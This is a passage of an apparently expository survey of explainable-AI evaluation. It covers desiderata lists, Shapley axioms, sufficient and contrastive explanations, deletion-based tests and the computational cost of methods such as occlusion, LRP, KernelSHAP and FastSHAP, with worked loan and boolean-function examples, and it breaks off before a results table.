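| Demand | Ribeiro and colleagues | Sokol and Flach | Samek and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | local fidelity | soundness | faithfulness/sufficiency | correctness | fidelity |
| Ease of reading | interpretability | complexity, parsimony | human interpretability | compactness, covariate complexity | parsimony, plausibility |
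| Similar explanations for similar cases | – | explanation invariance | – | continuity | continuity |
| Low computing cost | – | computational complexity | runtime | – | efficiency |
| Use with many models | model-agnostic | applicable model class | applicability | – | part of efficiency |
| Actionability | – | actionability | – | – | – |

Different lists can use the same word for different requirements. Sokol and Flach call an explanation complete if it generalises beyond the case it was produced for, and suggest measuring this by the share of cases it applies to. Samek and colleagues call integrated gradients complete because the scores add up to the model's output. The loan scores are complete in the second sense but not the first, because the same four numbers would be wrong for almost any other applicant.

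The lists agree most on faithfulness, which has also attracted the most effort. Of the 41 metric groups, 18 measure fidelity directly, three more measure it in part, 12 measure plausibility, and one, execution time, measures efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a property with few metrics isn't necessarily hard to measure, and computing time is about the easiest to measure. Actionability and sufficiency each appear only as a single group, with seven references and two references respectively.

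They also compare 30 earlier reviews, 16 of which list named desiderata. None of the 16 lists includes computing cost or actionability by name. One of the most recent, by Klein and colleagues, contains only faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Many of these reviews concentrate on metrics that need no human participants, which partly explains the absence of actionability but not of computing cost, since that can also be measured without participants.

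### Deriving the method from axioms

The lists describe good explanations and leave the developer to find a method that produces them. A rival approach starts with a few mathematical rules, called axioms, and works out which methods obey them. For Shapley values, Samek and colleagues give four:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total payoff. Despite its name, this axiom has nothing to do with computing cost.
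- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if the payoff is the sum of two simpler payoffs, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

A small example shows how the four axioms determine the scores. Suppose that another bank's model deducts 1 point for a low income alone, 2 for a missed payment alone and 5 for both together. We can split this into three simpler deductions. The first is 1 point whenever income is low. Missed payments are a dummy here, so by efficiency the whole −1 goes to income. The second is 2 points whenever there is a missed payment, and for the same reason the whole −2 goes to missed payments. The third is the remaining 2 points, which apply only when both problems are present. The two features contribute equally to this deduction, so by symmetry each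 gets −1. By linearity we can add the results, which gives −2 for income and −3 for missed payments.

Axioms have an advantage over a list of desiderata because a method either obeys an axiom or breaks it, while a developer can argue that almost any method is fairly interpretable. Even the requirement that scores add up rules out the plain gradient, which gave the only feature a score of zero in the earlier function that rises to 1 and then stays flat. But this requirement doesn't always single out one method. When a function returns the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients and Shapley values both meet it but divide the rise in output differently.

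The axioms also don't specify how to determine the model's output when some features are missing, which anyone computing a Shapley value must decide first. Samek and colleagues describe replacing the missing features with zeros or taking the average output over cases that share the known features. The axioms permit either method, and both earlier lists of loan scores, one with income at −0.5 and the other at +2.0, obey all four.

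The axioms don't cover most of the listed requirements other than faithfulness. They apply equally to four facts about an applicant and to 50,176 pixels, whether or not a reader recognises the units. They place no limit on computing time, and they require a score for age even though the applicant can't change it. Part of their appeal also comes from their original setting, in which players divide a payoff. Symmetry is an attractive rule for sharing money fairly, but a proof cannot establish that it helps someone understand a prediction.

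### Do the criteria matter to people?

The lists have a similar weakness because their compilers took the entries from earlier papers, examples and general principles of communication. An entry can therefore pass from list to list without anyone checking that it helps a user. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for developing methods without a defined user in mind and then testing them only for properties such as faithfulness and stability. Some studies do involve people but ask them which explanation is "better" without giving them a goal. Others ask participants to predict the model's output from the explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that success at such simplified tasks is a poor guide to success at real ones.

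The standard reply is that nobody can run a full user study for every method. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of testing. In the most realistic, people such as doctors use the explanations in their actual work. The second takes fewer resources and has laypeople do a simplified task. The third takes the fewest resources and replaces people with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property of interest. For example, the depth of a decision tree can stand in for how hard the tree is to read. Dembinsky and colleagues defend such proxies as objective and light on resources, but accept that they can't replace assessing whether an explanation helps anyone.

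The argument for proxies is stronger when the property is faithfulness. Suppose a heatmap for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass. The model may be relying on the grass, or the explanation method may have failed, and a person looking at the picture cannot tell which. Sokol and Flach add that just presenting people with an explanation can make them more likely to believe it. Asking people for their opinion is therefore a bad test of faithfulness, though it is still a good way to learn whether they understand the explanation.

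Proxies can also mislead. The metric with the most references in the 2025 review (119) compares explanations with a known correct answer. In some versions, researchers build the data so that they know which features matter, and in others, people mark the parts of an image or text that they consider important. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that there is no reason to expect a model to rely on the same parts as people. If a model relies on the grass in an image and people marked something else, a faithful explanation would score badly.

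Liao and colleagues propose choosing proxies according to what the explanation is for, and they surveyed two groups to find out which criteria matter for which use. The first was 35 specialists in explainable AI, recruited through researchers who had published on the subject. Each considered one of five applications (investment advice, loan approval, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending) and rated 12 criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for up to six uses of explanations. The second was 32 online workers, recruited with a filter for people who owned financial assets. They considered only investment advice, and they skipped one use, model improvement, because most had no relevant experience. Before starting, they had to pass at least half of 12 short exercises on what the criteria meant.

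These are the average ratings for three of the criteria:

| Use of the explanation | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model (specialists only) | 4.61 | 3.94 | 3.48 |
| Assessing what the system can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 3.78 |
| Supporting a decision | 4.22 | 4.07 | 3.97 |
| Adjusting the system's behaviour | 4.31 | 3.72 | 3.94 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.19 | 3.55 |
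| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 3.60 | 3.34 |

Faithfulness had the highest average across all uses, at 4.31, but it ranked first among the 12 criteria only for improving the model and for auditing. Comprehensibility scored slightly higher than faithfulness when people wanted a quick idea of what a system could do. One specialist commented that leaving out some details might help newcomers. Another thought explanations for adjusting the system could be less comprehensible because the user would have time to stop and think.

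The next highest overall averages were for being open about the explanation's limits (4.27) and communicating how certain the model is (4.20). Neither is among the seven desiderata in the 2025 review. Compactness averaged only 3.22, which is surprising because writers since Grice have so often asked for brevity. Liao and colleagues suggest that comprehensibility may better capture what people want, since a short explanation can still be hard to understand. The two groups disagreed most visibly about tailoring explanations to the individual, which the online workers rated 3.88 and the specialists 3.14. The specialists favoured interactive explanations for decisions and adjustments, whereas the workers may have preferred the system to supply the right details without being asked.

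The study supports the claim that priorities depend on how an explanation will be used more strongly than it supports any particular ranking. The ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and people who rate compactness low might still struggle with a long explanation. The type of application made no statistically significant difference, but with only about seven specialists per application, the study could have missed one. The 12 criteria came from existing lists and did not include computing cost, so the survey did not measure how much people would mind waiting for an explanation.

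Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to weight a method's scores on the different criteria and adding up the weighted scores for each use. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for comprehensibility, while method B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With the auditing ratings as weights, A gets 4.66 × 0.9 + 3.60 × 0.4 = 5.63 and B gets 5.68. B scores slightly higher even though auditing is the use in which faithfulness matters most, because a weighted sum lets comprehensibility make up for a lack of faithfulness. An auditor would do better to set a minimum level of faithfulness first and compare comprehensibility only among the methods that reach it.

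## What it means for an explanation to be sufficient

Something is sufficient if it is enough, so the word's meaning depends on what it has to be enough for. In writing about explanations it has four meanings:

- An explanation is sufficient if it answers the user's question. Swartout and Moore had this in mind when they asked for enough knowledge in an expert system.
- A set of input features is sufficient if their values fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take.
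- A set of input features is sufficient if the model's score stays high when the model receives those features alone.
- A cause is sufficient if it brings about the outcome.

A feature can be sufficient for a model's prediction without causing the predicted outcome. In the pneumonia model, a history of asthma might have been enough to make the network predict a low risk of death, but patients with asthma survived because they were treated earlier.

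*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical definitions of explanation properties and reports that papers often use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

### Subsets that fix the prediction

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the standard definition. Let f be the model, x the input and S a set of input features. S is a sufficient subset if

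f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z

The input on the left takes its values from x for the features in S and from z for all the others. The set of all features always meets this condition, so researchers look for a minimal sufficient subset, one that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature.

Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features and computes f = (a and b) or c. It returns 1 if a and b are both 1, or if c is 1, so it returns 1 for the input (1, 1, 1). Fixing c at 1 guarantees this result, and so does fixing both a and b at 1. Fixing only a does not, because f is 0 when b and c are both 0. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore {c} and {a, b}. Each is a sufficient explanation of the prediction, although they share no features.

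Here {a, b} is minimal even though {c} is smaller. Bassan, Huang and Katz call a subset like {a, b} subset-minimal, and a subset of the smallest possible size cardinally minimal. A simple search starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. It ends with {a, b} if it tries to drop c first, but with {c} if it tries to drop a first. The explanation a user receives can therefore depend on the order in which the program tries the features. Guaranteeing the smallest subset is much harder, and often infeasible for a large network.

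The loan refusal has only one sufficient subset, and it contains all four facts about the applicant. An income of 50 thousand, seven years in the job, an age of 50 or a clean payment record would each have led to approval with the other three facts unchanged, so we can't leave out any of the four. This explanation is correct, but it is as long as the full list of facts in the application.

Bassan, Huang and Katz report a common criticism that a guarantee over all possible inputs often requires so many features that the explanation becomes uninformative. The guarantee must also hold for impossible inputs, such as a 25-year-old who has been in the same job for 40 years. An even stricter definition requires one set of features to be sufficient for every prediction. In the example, {c} is not sufficient when c is 0, and {a, b} is not sufficient when both are 0, so only the full set meets this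 requirement.

### Sufficiency with high probability

A weaker definition allows exceptions. S is δ-sufficient if

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

where z is a random input that agrees with x on the features in S, and δ is a threshold such as 0.95. Suppose that each feature in the example is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we fix a at 1, f is 0 only when b and c are both 0, which happens a quarter of the time. So {a} is 0.75-sufficient.

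The 75 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because f is already 1 for five of the eight possible inputs when nothing is fixed, a probability of 0.625. At a threshold of 0.6, the empty set would count as a sufficient explanation. A reader told that a fact makes the prediction 75 per cent certain also needs to know how certain it was without that fact.

In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues, who had developed LIME, introduced a method of this kind called Anchors. An anchor is an if–then rule that holds for the input being explained, and its precision is the share of inputs matching the rule for which the model makes the same prediction. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) applied the method to a model that uses US census records to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The model predicted that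 one person, a 38-year-old man who worked 50 hours a week in farming or fishing, did not earn more than that.

When Dasgupta and colleagues set the required precision at 0.5, the method returned a rule that matched 7,438 people in the test data. The model made the same prediction for 7,049 of them, a precision of 95 per cent. At 0.95, the method returned a longer rule, which matched only 1,690 people but had a precision of 98 per cent. Its three conditions were a low level of education, no capital gains and a survey weight of at most 116,736. Statisticians use the survey weight to scale a sample up to the whole population. It may help to pick out people who get the same prediction, but nobody would recognise it as a reason for a low income.

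Methods that estimate precision from random samples can also miss rare exceptions. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) instead proves sufficiency, for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. The features outside the explanation may vary only within a small distance of their original values. In an example from credit data, small changes in either of two features could reverse a positive output, although a user looking at the plots might conclude that a third feature alone secured it. A proof covers every input within the chosen distance, but it offers no assurance to someone whose circumstances change by more than that.

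### What Shapley values leave out

To calculate Shapley values for f = (a and b) or c at (1, 1, 1), we need the average output for each set of fixed features:

| Fixed at 1 | Average of f |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.625 |
| a | 0.75 |
| b | 0.75 |
| c | 1 |
| any two, or all three | 1 |

Feature a adds 0.125 if nothing else is fixed, 0.25 if only b is fixed, and nothing once c is fixed. The Shapley formula weights the first amount by 1/3 and the second by 1/6, which gives a score of 0.083. Feature b gets the same score by symmetry. Feature c adds 0.375 if nothing else is fixed and 0.25 if only a or only b is fixed, which gives a score of 0.208. The three scores add up to 0.375, the difference between the output and its average.

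The scores correctly rank c first, but they don't show that c alone guarantees the output. The model g = c and (a or b) also returns 1 for the input (1, 1, 1), but c is not sufficient in g, because g is 0 if a and b are both 0. Yet c's Shapley value is 0.458 in g, more than twice as high as in f. The scores add up to the gap between the output and the model's average, and this gap is larger for g because its average is only 0.375.

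Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a more serious criticism, that Shapley values can give nonzero scores to irrelevant features. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset, and irrelevant otherwise. In one of their examples, the model's output equals x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient subset is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant. With all inputs equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.25 for x₁, −0.375 for x₂ and +0.125 for x₃. The value for x₃ is not zero because x₃ = 1 would raise the output if x₁ were 0.

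Huang and Marques-Silva also found models in which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, or give a relevant feature a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

Misleading scores can arise in ordinary situations. Suppose a lender adds 1 percentage point to the interest rate of everyone who applies through an employer's scheme. Other applicants pay 4 extra points if they have missed a payment and none if they haven't. A member of the scheme with a clean record pays 1 extra point, and her membership alone determines this. If the four combinations of membership and payment record are equally common, the average surcharge is 1.5 points. Learning only that she is a member lowers the expected surcharge from 1.5 to 1. If we already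 know that her record is clean, learning that she is a member raises it from 0.5 to 1. The Shapley value averages these two changes, so membership gets 0, while the clean record, which made no difference to what she pays, gets −0.5.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the objection that Shapley values and sufficient subsets may measure different things. It replies that the most important features can have a Shapley value of 0, whereas earlier writers had justified Shapley values by claiming that only features without influence would score 0.

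The objection is right about the mathematics. Shapley values divide the gap between a prediction and the average, and the lender's scores do sum to that gap. The scores also don't break the dummy axiom, which applies only to features that add nothing to any subset. But the reply is right about how people are likely to read the scores. A borrower who sees a 0 next to her membership will conclude that it had no effect on her surcharge.

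Huang and Marques-Silva have since narrowed their criticism. With Olivier Létoffé, they now argue that the problem is v(S), the value given to each subset, and not Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) proposes several replacements for the usual average output. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts one that gives a subset the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. This function is inspired by game theory, where researchers use similar ones to measure voting power.

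With this change, the scheme member's scores become 1 for membership and 0 for the clean record, and x₃ also gets 0 in the copying example. But the scores still can't replace a list of the subsets. For both f and g, they are 2/3 for c and 1/6 each for a and b, although c is sufficient only in f.

### Tests that delete features

Researchers who work on text often measure sufficiency by how much of the model's score survives when it sees only the words in the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as one half of a pair of erasure tests. The best-known versions come from ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues built for models that justify their answers with a passage from the text, called a rationale. If p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, then

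sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.84 when the model sees only the rationale, and 0.35 when it sees only the rest of the review. Sufficiency is the drop from 0.90 in the first case (0.06), and comprehensiveness is the drop in the second (0.55). Despite its name, a low sufficiency value is good, because it means the rationale alone was enough to keep the score almost unchanged. A high comprehensiveness value is good because it means the rest of the review was not enough to keep the score high without the rationale.

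An explanation can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. If a review contains two equally damning sentences, quoting either one may give almost perfect sufficiency, but comprehensiveness will be close to zero because the other sentence remains when we delete the quoted one.

A passage can have perfect sufficiency on this measure without being a sufficient subset, because the measure tests only what happens when the rest of the text is deleted, not when it is replaced with other words. "This film is a delight" may score 0.84 alone, but the model might change its answer if "Nobody could honestly claim that" came before it.

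Some models choose their own rationale. One part of the network, the selector, picks out words, and another, the predictor, sees only those words. The selected words may still not be sufficient for the whole model to make the same prediction, as an example from Camburu shows. Suppose that whenever a review contains "very good", the selector passes on only "very", and the predictor has learnt to respond to "very" with the top score. The explanation then omits "good", which was essential. If we give the whole model a text containing only "very", the selector picks nothing and the model returns a neutral score. Camburu therefore recommends running the model on its own selection and checking that the prediction stays the same.

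The usual test for images is pixel-flipping, which deletes pixels in order of their scores and records how fast the network's output falls. Samek and colleagues ran it on two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. All the explanation methods did much better than deleting pixels at random. A method's result also depends partly on the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which they attribute to VGG-16's simpler structure.

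Pixel-flipping is closer to a test of comprehensiveness than of sufficiency. Suppose we apply it to f = (a and b) or c, setting removed features to 0. Removing c has no effect because a and b are still there, so the output falls only when we also remove a or b. Feature scores therefore do well on this test if removing the highest-scored features first quickly disables every sufficient subset. Identifying one subset that works alone does not improve the result.

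A rapid fall can also be misleading, as it was for the mountain dog photograph, which still looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues note that integrated gradients had in effect produced an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person sees the same thing but the network gives a very different output. A small change can disrupt the network's calculations without removing anything that makes the image look like a dog, so the network's sensitivity to those pixels doesn't make them its evidence for a dog.

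### Inputs the model never saw

Any deletion test has to put something in place of the deleted features. A grey square over a dog's face hides the face but also adds a new shape to the picture, and pictures like this probably never appeared in the network's training data. Camburu notes that replacing features and omitting them can both create unfamiliar inputs and make the resulting scores unreliable. If the output falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the network's unpredictable response to an unfamiliar picture.

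Deleting words can also make a subset of the input look sufficient when it isn't a real reason for the prediction. Camburu imagines a model that rates the taste of a beer by linking each word of judgement to the nearest aspect of the beer. Given "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", it takes its score from the first "amazing". But if we blank out all but "Tastes" and the second "amazing", the model links those two words and still gives a high score, so they pass the test even though the second "amazing" described the smell.

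Even in the loan example, the choice of replacement values can change which facts are sufficient for the same model and applicant. If missing facts take the average applicant's values, then income plus any two of the other three facts is enough for a refusal. The strict definition required all four facts.

One remedy for images is inpainting, which fills in the missing pixels to match their surroundings. Samek and colleagues used a simple inpainting algorithm throughout their pixel-flipping experiments to avoid visible artefacts. But the mountain dog still lost its score, so an image can look natural and still trigger an unnatural response. A more powerful program could use a dog's body to reconstruct its missing face, restoring the evidence that the test was supposed to remove.

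Another remedy is to take replacement values from real data. Bassan, Huang and Katz distinguish drawing each feature independently from using a collection of real cases, which preserves the relationships between features. Using real cases would never produce a 25-year-old with 40 years in the same job. But few records match on many features at once, and no two photographs are likely to match on thousands of pixels.

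Researchers have also tried retraining the network on images with the pixels removed, so that its training data includes such gaps. But the retrained network is a different model, and it may learn to use evidence that the original did not use. Its results would then reveal more about the information left in the images than about how the original network used it.

### Is sufficiency part of faithfulness?

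Samek and colleagues treat faithfulness and sufficiency as a single requirement. Jacovi and Goldberg treat sufficiency as one test of faithfulness, but note that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others. That assumption fails for f, because how much a matters depends on b and c.

Dasgupta and colleagues work out the connection in more detail. They divide faithfulness into two properties, each of which is a probability:

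consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | x′ has the same explanation as x )

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | the explanation of x also holds for x′ )

where x′ is another input of the kind that the model will meet in practice. Suppose a model labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency requires the same label for every other picture with that explanation. Sufficiency requires it for every picture that contains a zebra, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". For an anchor, sufficiency is the same thing as precision.

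These definitions compare real inputs, so they avoid the problem of deleted features, but they are harder to apply to feature scores. Shapley values have perfect consistency because they add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output. But it is unclear when one applicant's scores also apply to another. "Income: −0.5" might apply to everyone who earns 40 thousand, or only to people who match the applicant in every respect.

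Dasgupta and colleagues tested four ways of explaining a simple model that judged film reviews:

| Explanation | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| An anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| The whole review | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first three results are in the expected order, since the top row uses direct knowledge of the model and the first word of a review is an arbitrary choice. The zeros at the bottom come from the estimation method. Using the whole review as the explanation is perfectly consistent and sufficient by definition, but no two reviews were identical, so there was nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if an explainer never gives the same explanation twice, no finite sample can establish whether it is faithful in their sense.

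The values also depend on the population the model is applied to. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two populations with different shares of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency in one (0.93) and Shapley-based scores had the highest in the other (0.89). A bank that tests its explanations on existing customers can't assume that the results will hold for new ones.

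An explanation can be sufficient without being faithful to how the model works. Suppose a program computes f by checking c first, returning 1 if c is 1, and otherwise checking a and b. For the input (1, 1, 1), it stops after checking c. The subset {a, b} is sufficient, but "the program returned 1 because a and b were both 1" misdescribes what happened. An explanation can also be faithful without being sufficient. The statement that fixing a raises the probability of a 1 from 0.625 to 0.75 is accurate, but fixing a doesn't determine the output.

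Camburu describes a similar split in a model that gives a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", 0.7 if it contains only "nice", and 0.6 if it contains only "good". For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" has about three times the value of "very", although the model finds "very good" and returns 0.9 before it checks for "nice". Camburu accepts both explanations as correct. The subset describes this prediction in isolation, and the Shapley values describe how the model behaves across altered versions of the review.

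So it is better to treat sufficiency as a separate requirement from faithfulness. If an explanation claims that certain features are enough for the prediction, it is faithful only if that claim is true. Whether it should make such a claim depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Someone who wants a different outcome needs to know what could change it. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values we can alter, with the others fixed, to change the prediction. For f at (1, 1, 1), the minimal contrastive reasons are {a, c} and {b, c}. Changing c alone leaves the output at 1 because a and b are still enough to keep it there, so a reader who learns only that c was enough may wrongly expect that changing c will change the output.

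Huang and Marques-Silva explain that every sufficient subset must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, we could change the prediction by altering the contrastive features while holding the sufficient subset fixed, which is impossible because fixing that subset guarantees the prediction. A complete list of sufficient subsets therefore determines all the contrastive reasons, and vice versa, but a single sufficient subset does not.

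Contrastive reasons are much more useful to the refused applicant, because each of the four contains one fact, while the only sufficient subset repeats the whole application. A sufficient subset is more useful to an auditor checking for discrimination. If a subset without age guarantees the decision, changing age alone could not have altered it. In this case no such subset exists, so the auditor learns that age mattered.

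Minimal subsets can also leave out information a reader would want. Camburu gives the example of a model that rates a beer by adding up scores for each aspect. If a review mentions an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste, the scores for smell and taste cancel out. The minimal sufficient subset contains only "amazing" and "appearance", so the explanation omits the bad taste even though it lowered the rating.

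Bassan, Huang and Katz cite three studies in which sufficient or contrastive reasons helped people predict a model's output better than additive feature scores did. This is plausible, because a rule that guarantees a prediction lets people recognise when the model will make it again. The studies are weaker evidence that the same explanations would help people with other tasks.

Subhash and colleagues describe how users' needs differ. A loan applicant or a heart patient wants a short list of features to change, and changing them has to work, so contrastive reasons suit them best. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions would rather spend time ruling out false leads than miss a real one, and so would want every minimal sufficient subset rather than just one. There may be a great many. For example, if a model returns 1 whenever at least ten of its twenty yes-or-no features are 1,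 an input of twenty 1s has 184,756 minimal sufficient subsets.

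## What it costs to compute an explanation

Some feature scores take a few thousandths of a second to compute, while finding a minimal sufficient subset for one photograph can take hours. Researchers usually compare methods by counting passes through the network. A forward pass runs an input through the network to get the output, and a backward pass works from the output back to the input, as it does when computing a gradient. The number of passes doesn't depend on the machine, and it shows how the amount of computation grows with the number of input features.

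A single-evaluation explanation takes a small, fixed number of passes through the model, however many input features there are. The low number of passes matters when someone is waiting, such as a bank clerk with a customer at the desk. It also matters to researchers who want to explain every prediction in a large dataset, for instance to check whether a network relies on something it shouldn't.

### Counting passes

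Occlusion takes a new forward pass for every position of the grey square. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a square 32 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time has (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions in each direction, or 169 in total. Moving it 8 pixels at a time gives a finer heatmap but takes 25 × 25 = 625 passes. Moving it one pixel at a time takes 37,249.

Exact Shapley values take far more computation. The formula uses the model's output for every subset of the features, so each extra feature doubles the work. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets. If we divide a photograph into a 14 by 14 grid and treat each of the 196 squares as one feature, the number of subsets has 60 digits. If we also fill in the missing features from 100 real cases and average the results, each subset takes 100 passes through the model.

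For integrated gradients, the number of passes depends on how many points we check along the line from baseline to input, not on the number of features. More points bring the result closer to the exact average. Samek and colleagues used five points on each of five lines with random starting points, which makes 25 evaluations. They timed this version against occlusion with 169 positions and layer-wise relevance propagation, on the same graphics processor:

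| Method | Passes per explanation | Explanations per second, VGG-16 | Explanations per second, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 169 forward | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 25 forward, 25 backward | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 204.1 | 188.7 |

At the VGG-16 speeds, explaining a million photographs would take nearly five days with occlusion, two days with integrated gradients and 82 minutes with relevance propagation.

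The pass counts predict these results fairly well. Relevance propagation takes about three times as long as a forward pass. If each evaluation in integrated gradients takes equally long, 25 of them are equivalent to 75 forward passes, so integrated gradients should be 2.25 times as fast as occlusion. On VGG-16 it was 2.4 times as fast. The ranking of these two methods depends on the settings. Moving the square 32 pixels at a time would take only 49 passes and make occlusion faster, but the heatmap would be very coarse.

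### How one backward pass can score every pixel

Relevance propagation reuses the results of the forward pass. While computing the prediction, the computer stores the activity of every unit, and on the way back it uses these numbers to work out each unit's share of the relevance. In the simplest version of the rule, unit j receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] × Rₖ

where aⱼ is the activity of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the layer above, and Rₖ is the relevance of unit k. Suppose that unit k has a relevance of 3, and that its two inputs supplied 4 and 2 of its total of 6. They then receive 2 and 1. The computer uses each connection once on the way up and once on the way down, so all 50,176 pixels get their scores together.

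Computing a single gradient also takes little computation, but in deep networks gradients change so erratically from one input to the next that other methods average many of them. Samek and colleagues show that a version of the rule that favours positive contributions achieves some of the same smoothing in a single backward pass.

However, the method works only if the network consists of a sequence of standard layers or the developer can convert it into one. Each type of layer also needs its own rule. Researchers had to devise special rules for networks that read text word by word and for attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs parts of its input against each other.

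### Exact Shapley values for some models

Exact Shapley values probably have no such shortcut in general. When we average over the missing features, the prediction minus the sum of the scores equals the model's average output. For f = (a and b) or c at the input (1, 1, 1), this gives 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, so f returns 1 for five of its eight inputs. A fast way to compute exact scores would therefore give us a fast way to count the inputs for which any yes-or-no function returns 1, and computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

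In 2021, Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that if the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. Both are intractable even for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

Shapley values are easy to compute for the loan model because it is a plain weighted sum, whose average is simple to calculate. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) notes that the computation needed for a linear model grows only in proportion to the number of features.

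Decision trees, which ask a series of questions and end at a leaf that holds the output, also allow an exact calculation. In 2020 Scott Lundberg and colleagues published a method whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. The idea is easiest to see with a single baseline applicant. Take a leaf with the value w. Suppose that, of the features on the path to it, p meet the path's conditions only with our applicant's values and q only with the baseline's, while any others meet them with both. A mixture of the two applicants reaches the leaf only if it takes all p features from our applicant and all q from the baseline. The Shapley formula then gives

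- w × (p − 1)! × q! / (p + q)! to each of the p features
- −w × p! × (q − 1)! / (p + q)! to each of the q features

For example, if a leaf deducts 5 points for a low income together with a missed payment, and the baseline applicant has neither, then p = 2 and q = 0, so each of the two features gets −2.5. Adding up the results for all the leaves gives the tree's scores, and adding up the trees' scores gives the forest's. With 20 features, 32 leaves and five questions on each path, this takes at most 160 small calculations instead of evaluating 1,048,576 subsets.

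### Sampling subsets

For neural networks, the usual solution is to estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, draws random subsets S and looks for the scores φ that minimise the average of

[ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the sum covers the features in S. In other words, the scores of any group of features should add up to the effect that the group has on the output. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large subsets most often and requires the scores for all the features to add up exactly. With enough samples, the result approaches the exact Shapley values, so users can choose between a quick rough answer and a slow accurate one.

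In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) timed KernelSHAP on photographs divided into 196 squares. KernelSHAP took 1,089.5 minutes to explain 1,000 photographs, about 65 seconds each. Its estimates of the Shapley values were still inaccurate, judging by how noisy the heatmaps looked.

### Training a second network to explain the first

KernelSHAP computes each explanation from scratch. An amortised explainer is a second network trained to explain the original model's predictions, and it produces each explanation in one pass. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023), a survey of ways to speed up explanation, notes that this makes the time per explanation constant, but that it is hard to find a training method that balances speed against quality.

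In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), Dabkowski and Gal trained networks to mark the part of a photograph that an image classifier relies on. They explained three classifiers and had to train a separate network for each, on 250,000 images. A developer who replaced the classifier would have to train a new network to explain it.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen et al., 2018) introduced L2X, which trains two networks together. One, the selector, picks a few features of each input, and the other is trained to reproduce the original model's output from those features alone. Chen and colleagues tested L2X on artificial data whose relevant features they knew. In one dataset, the relevant features changed with the sign of the first feature, and L2X identified them better than LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods did.

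FastSHAP uses the same squared error as KernelSHAP but minimises it over a collection of training inputs, by adjusting the parameters of the explainer network. It therefore doesn't need a training set of correct Shapley values, which would take too much computation to produce. The network's scores may not add up exactly to the required total, so Jethani and colleagues spread any difference equally over the features. Suppose an explainer gives our loan applicant −0.45 for income, −0.30 for years in job, −0.35 for age and −0.40 for missed payments. These add up to −1.5 instead of −1.6, so each score is lowered by 0.025. Income and age move closer to their exact values and the other two move away, but the total squared error halves. The correction can never increase this error.

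These are their results for photographs from ten classes:

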